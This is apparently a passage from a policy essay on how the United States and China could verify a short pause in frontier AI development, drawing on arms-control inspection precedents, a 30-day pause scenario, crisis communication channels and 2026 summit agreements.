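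Research on algorithms needs far fewer chips. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a cheat would eventually need a bigger site to test them.

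### Inspections with a deadline

Earlier treaties set inspection deadlines in hours. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before landing. They named the base only after they arrived, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Both sides did this routinely until 2001. The inspectors could visit only places on an agreed list, and each country relied on its own intelligence to find anything missing from it.

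The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place where it suspects a breach, and the accused state may not refuse. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice. The host can then delay their entry for up to 108 hours, and they may stay for 84 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. If the host uses all its time, five days pass between the notice and the first look inside. A state could move a lot of files in that time, though not a hall full of chips. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the host must also start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

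No state has demanded one of these inspections. A government that did so would have to make a public accusation, might have to reveal how it got its information, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, adds that states do not demand inspections when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing would prompt an inspection without an accusation. This would remove some of the embarrassment, but a trigger would need to be very accurate. If 50 sites each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, there would be about 15 false alarms a month.

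The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection if it thinks a state's declarations are incomplete. Its standard agreement sets no deadline and requires only prompt action after consulting the state. Romania invited such an inspection in 1992. When the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea in February 1993, North Korea refused and a month later announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dispute led to American plans in 1994 to bomb Yongbyon. If China or the United States refused an inspection during an AI crisis, the other would probably take the refusal as proof of guilt.

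The best precedent for improvised verification is Cuba in 1962. Khrushchev had agreed to let the United Nations verify that the missiles were gone, but Fidel Castro would not allow inspectors in. The Soviet Union instead shipped the missiles home on open decks, and crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could photograph them. The Americans had counted them all within about two weeks of the deal. Leaders who badly want a way out can accept rough evidence, but it helped that missiles are large and that nobody can copy one before sending it home.

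### Inspectors and secrets

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive buildings that inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Civilian and military AI run on the same machines, so a close inspection would also expose a country's military and economic secrets.

Giving inspectors access could be dangerous in a crisis. An inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it, and one who reads a company's research notes may take home the ideas that put the company ahead. The leading country has more to lose from sharing research notes, so it has a defensible reason to refuse the inspections its rival most wants.

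Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, hopes for technology that would let a state prove it was following the rules without revealing its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a simpler method called managed access, in which the host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. This works well for verifying a shutdown, since inspectors can still see that a covered machine is unplugged, but badly if they need to know which experiment a machine is running.

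AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) would accept the loss of secrecy and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and could read, but not change, staff messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI to search them for violations. This would let them enforce detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work alone.

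The essay argues that states would lose little by this because rivals can steal most of these secrets anyway. That seems too optimistic. Theft takes time and usually yields only part of what a spy wants, and a spy who steals a company's messages may not understand them without questioning the staff. But the argument becomes stronger as an intelligence explosion approaches, because a government might then rather share last year's methods than risk a war over next year's. Hendrycks suggested the premise of whole-lab inspection. It fits his view that rivals are safer when they can see each other's projects, although inspectors would also learn what their governments need to know to sabotage those projects.

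### A 30-day pause

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree one Monday to pause for 30 days. Each orders its companies to stop training new models and stop using AI agents for research on models, but lets them keep serving customers with models already released. Each hands over a list of its AI sites above 10 megawatts, with the number of chips at each, and promises not to move any chips. Nobody has tried this, so the times below are rough judgements.

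| Time | What each side could confirm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | The other government has issued its orders, and the largest training sites on its list have shut down | Published orders, satellite images, power readings and a few inspectors |
| Within two weeks | Chip counts at the main sites match the list, the machines still running appear to serve customers, and no obvious large site is missing | Physical counts, company records, interviews and a satellite search |
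| Not at all | There is no well-hidden site, nobody is testing ideas on a few chips, no copies of existing models are running elsewhere, and the rival will not race again on day 31 | None |

The first row depends on preparation. Under the 1987 missile treaty's timetable, inspectors could reach a listed site in about two days. Under the slowest timetable the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, they would still be outside the site after 72 hours. They would also need visas, interpreters and someone who can recognize a training cluster.

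The two governments would have to define what they were pausing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed treaties and found a thousandfold difference in the size of training run they would ban. For a month-long pause, a crude rule such as "these 20 sites are off" would be better than an exact rule that takes weeks to negotiate.

The evidence would be incomplete, but it could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose an American president thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close to an intelligence explosion and a 30% chance that it would cheat on a pause. Suppose also that two weeks of checks would catch a cheat 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to about 15%, and the chance that China is both close and still advancing is only about 7%. If the president had begun with a 60% suspicion of cheating, the final figure would be about 19%. Both are well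 below the 40% threshold in the first example of the rule for when an attack is worthwhile. (These sums assume that a China close to success would be no more likely to cheat, which is generous.)

The pause would also give each side time to spread its work over many sites, where it would be harder to attack, and this could make the other side reluctant to agree. No inspector can stop people from copying model weights, so the ban on moving chips is the important one. Cameras and vehicle records could show whether a state was complying with it. The pause should also ban new air defences around data centres, because they could alarm the other side.

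An agreement would also need rules for ambiguous evidence. If power use at a listed site jumped on the ninth day, the operator might be testing its cooling system. Both governments could agree beforehand that the host would have 24 hours to explain the jump and admit inspectors, and that neither side would resume work or put its forces on alert in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten leave responses to detected violations for later research.

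### Crisis channels and ready-made plans

*The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier* describes how an American president might reach such a deal. It predicts a scramble of two to four weeks in which about 15 people make most of the decisions, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States and China would then sign an interim deal lasting about three months, verified by spies, satellites and inspectors, and use that time to work out a more durable arrangement. The plan assumes that someone can tell when runaway self-improvement is about to begin, because the pause would start just before it.

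According to the essay, fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying limits on frontier AI. It recommends that they concentrate on tools officials already trust and leave elaborate hardware until the interim deal, when far more money would be available. That is sensible advice for the first month, but the deal's three months may not be enough to develop the hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a tamper-proof processor that would monitor an existing AI chip, in somewhat under two years. Even if an emergency programme cut that to one year, a deal signed before work started would expire nine months before the device was ready.

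*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what plans the American government would need if it took over AGI development. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and an expert board would have legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. A geopolitics division would keep response plans for specific emergencies, including a threat of military action, the theft of model weights and an adversary achieving AGI. The project would also develop its own verification technology.

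No such project exists, and private companies could not do all of this themselves. But the government could write the response plans now. It could also copy CRITIC, the emergency messaging system that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model. The United States set it up in 1959, and in its first year it cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AI company that detects a theft or an alarming new ability has no equally clear route to the president.

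A message to the rival government can be harder to deliver. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. A channel for AI would need people on duty at both ends with authority to talk even during a quarrel. They would also need prepared messages, such as a standard notice that a company's AI agent has entered a foreign network by accident.

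### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China made some progress on talking to each other in 2026 but almost none on verification. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI. When Xi came to Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. This agreement is the most useful one so far for crisis stability, although New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) calls the summit "short on breakthroughs".

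The two governments describe even that agreement in different terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. Neither statement defines an incident, so officials might disagree over whether to use the channel for a suspected training run or only for events such as the hacking of a hospital. This omission matters more than the difference in terms, which translators can manage.

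The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could slow an accidental escalation if both armed forces followed it, but nobody has explained how either side would check the other's compliance.

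Trump told the same gathering that he opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had tightened chip export limits just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes the leaders left open. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries could start by testing a power sensor or practising an inspection at a small data centre. Neither step would commit either government to a pause.

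Wider diplomacy is further behind. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. A UN body could still supply inspectors from neutral countries in a crisis, if it existed by then.

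### Would a pause help the laggard or the cheat?

Vice President JD Vance raised the usual American objection when asked about a pause: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If the leader stops alone, the laggard catches up, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues a laggard may keep racing for that reason. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but the leader gives up the further lead it would have gained. If its research is running at five times the old pace, it loses five months of progress in a one-month pause, while a rival still at the old pace loses one.

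*The Scramble* replies that China learns a great deal from watching and copying American models, so it would also slow down if American companies did. By the essay's rough guess, China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. If that is right, the United States would still be ahead a month into a pause that China ignored, but the president would have to rely on a guess about the rival that caused the alarm.

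A cheat's gain depends on how many chips it can hide and for how long. Suppose a Chinese developer normally uses 200,000 chips for research and secretly keeps 10,000 of them running during the pause. If researchers and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, its research continues at about 22% of the usual pace, and in 30 days it makes about a week's progress. With 100,000 hidden chips it makes about three weeks' progress, which is still too little to wipe out a six-month lead.

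The danger is greater if the cheat already has AI that makes its research five times faster. In a month, the 10,000 hidden chips would then produce about as much progress as five weeks at the old pace, and in a year, more than 13 months' worth. A president could therefore accept a 30-day pause without finding every site of that size. But a year-long pause would give a cheat with one such site enough time to overtake a country that was six months ahead, so each renewal would need more intrusive inspections than the last.
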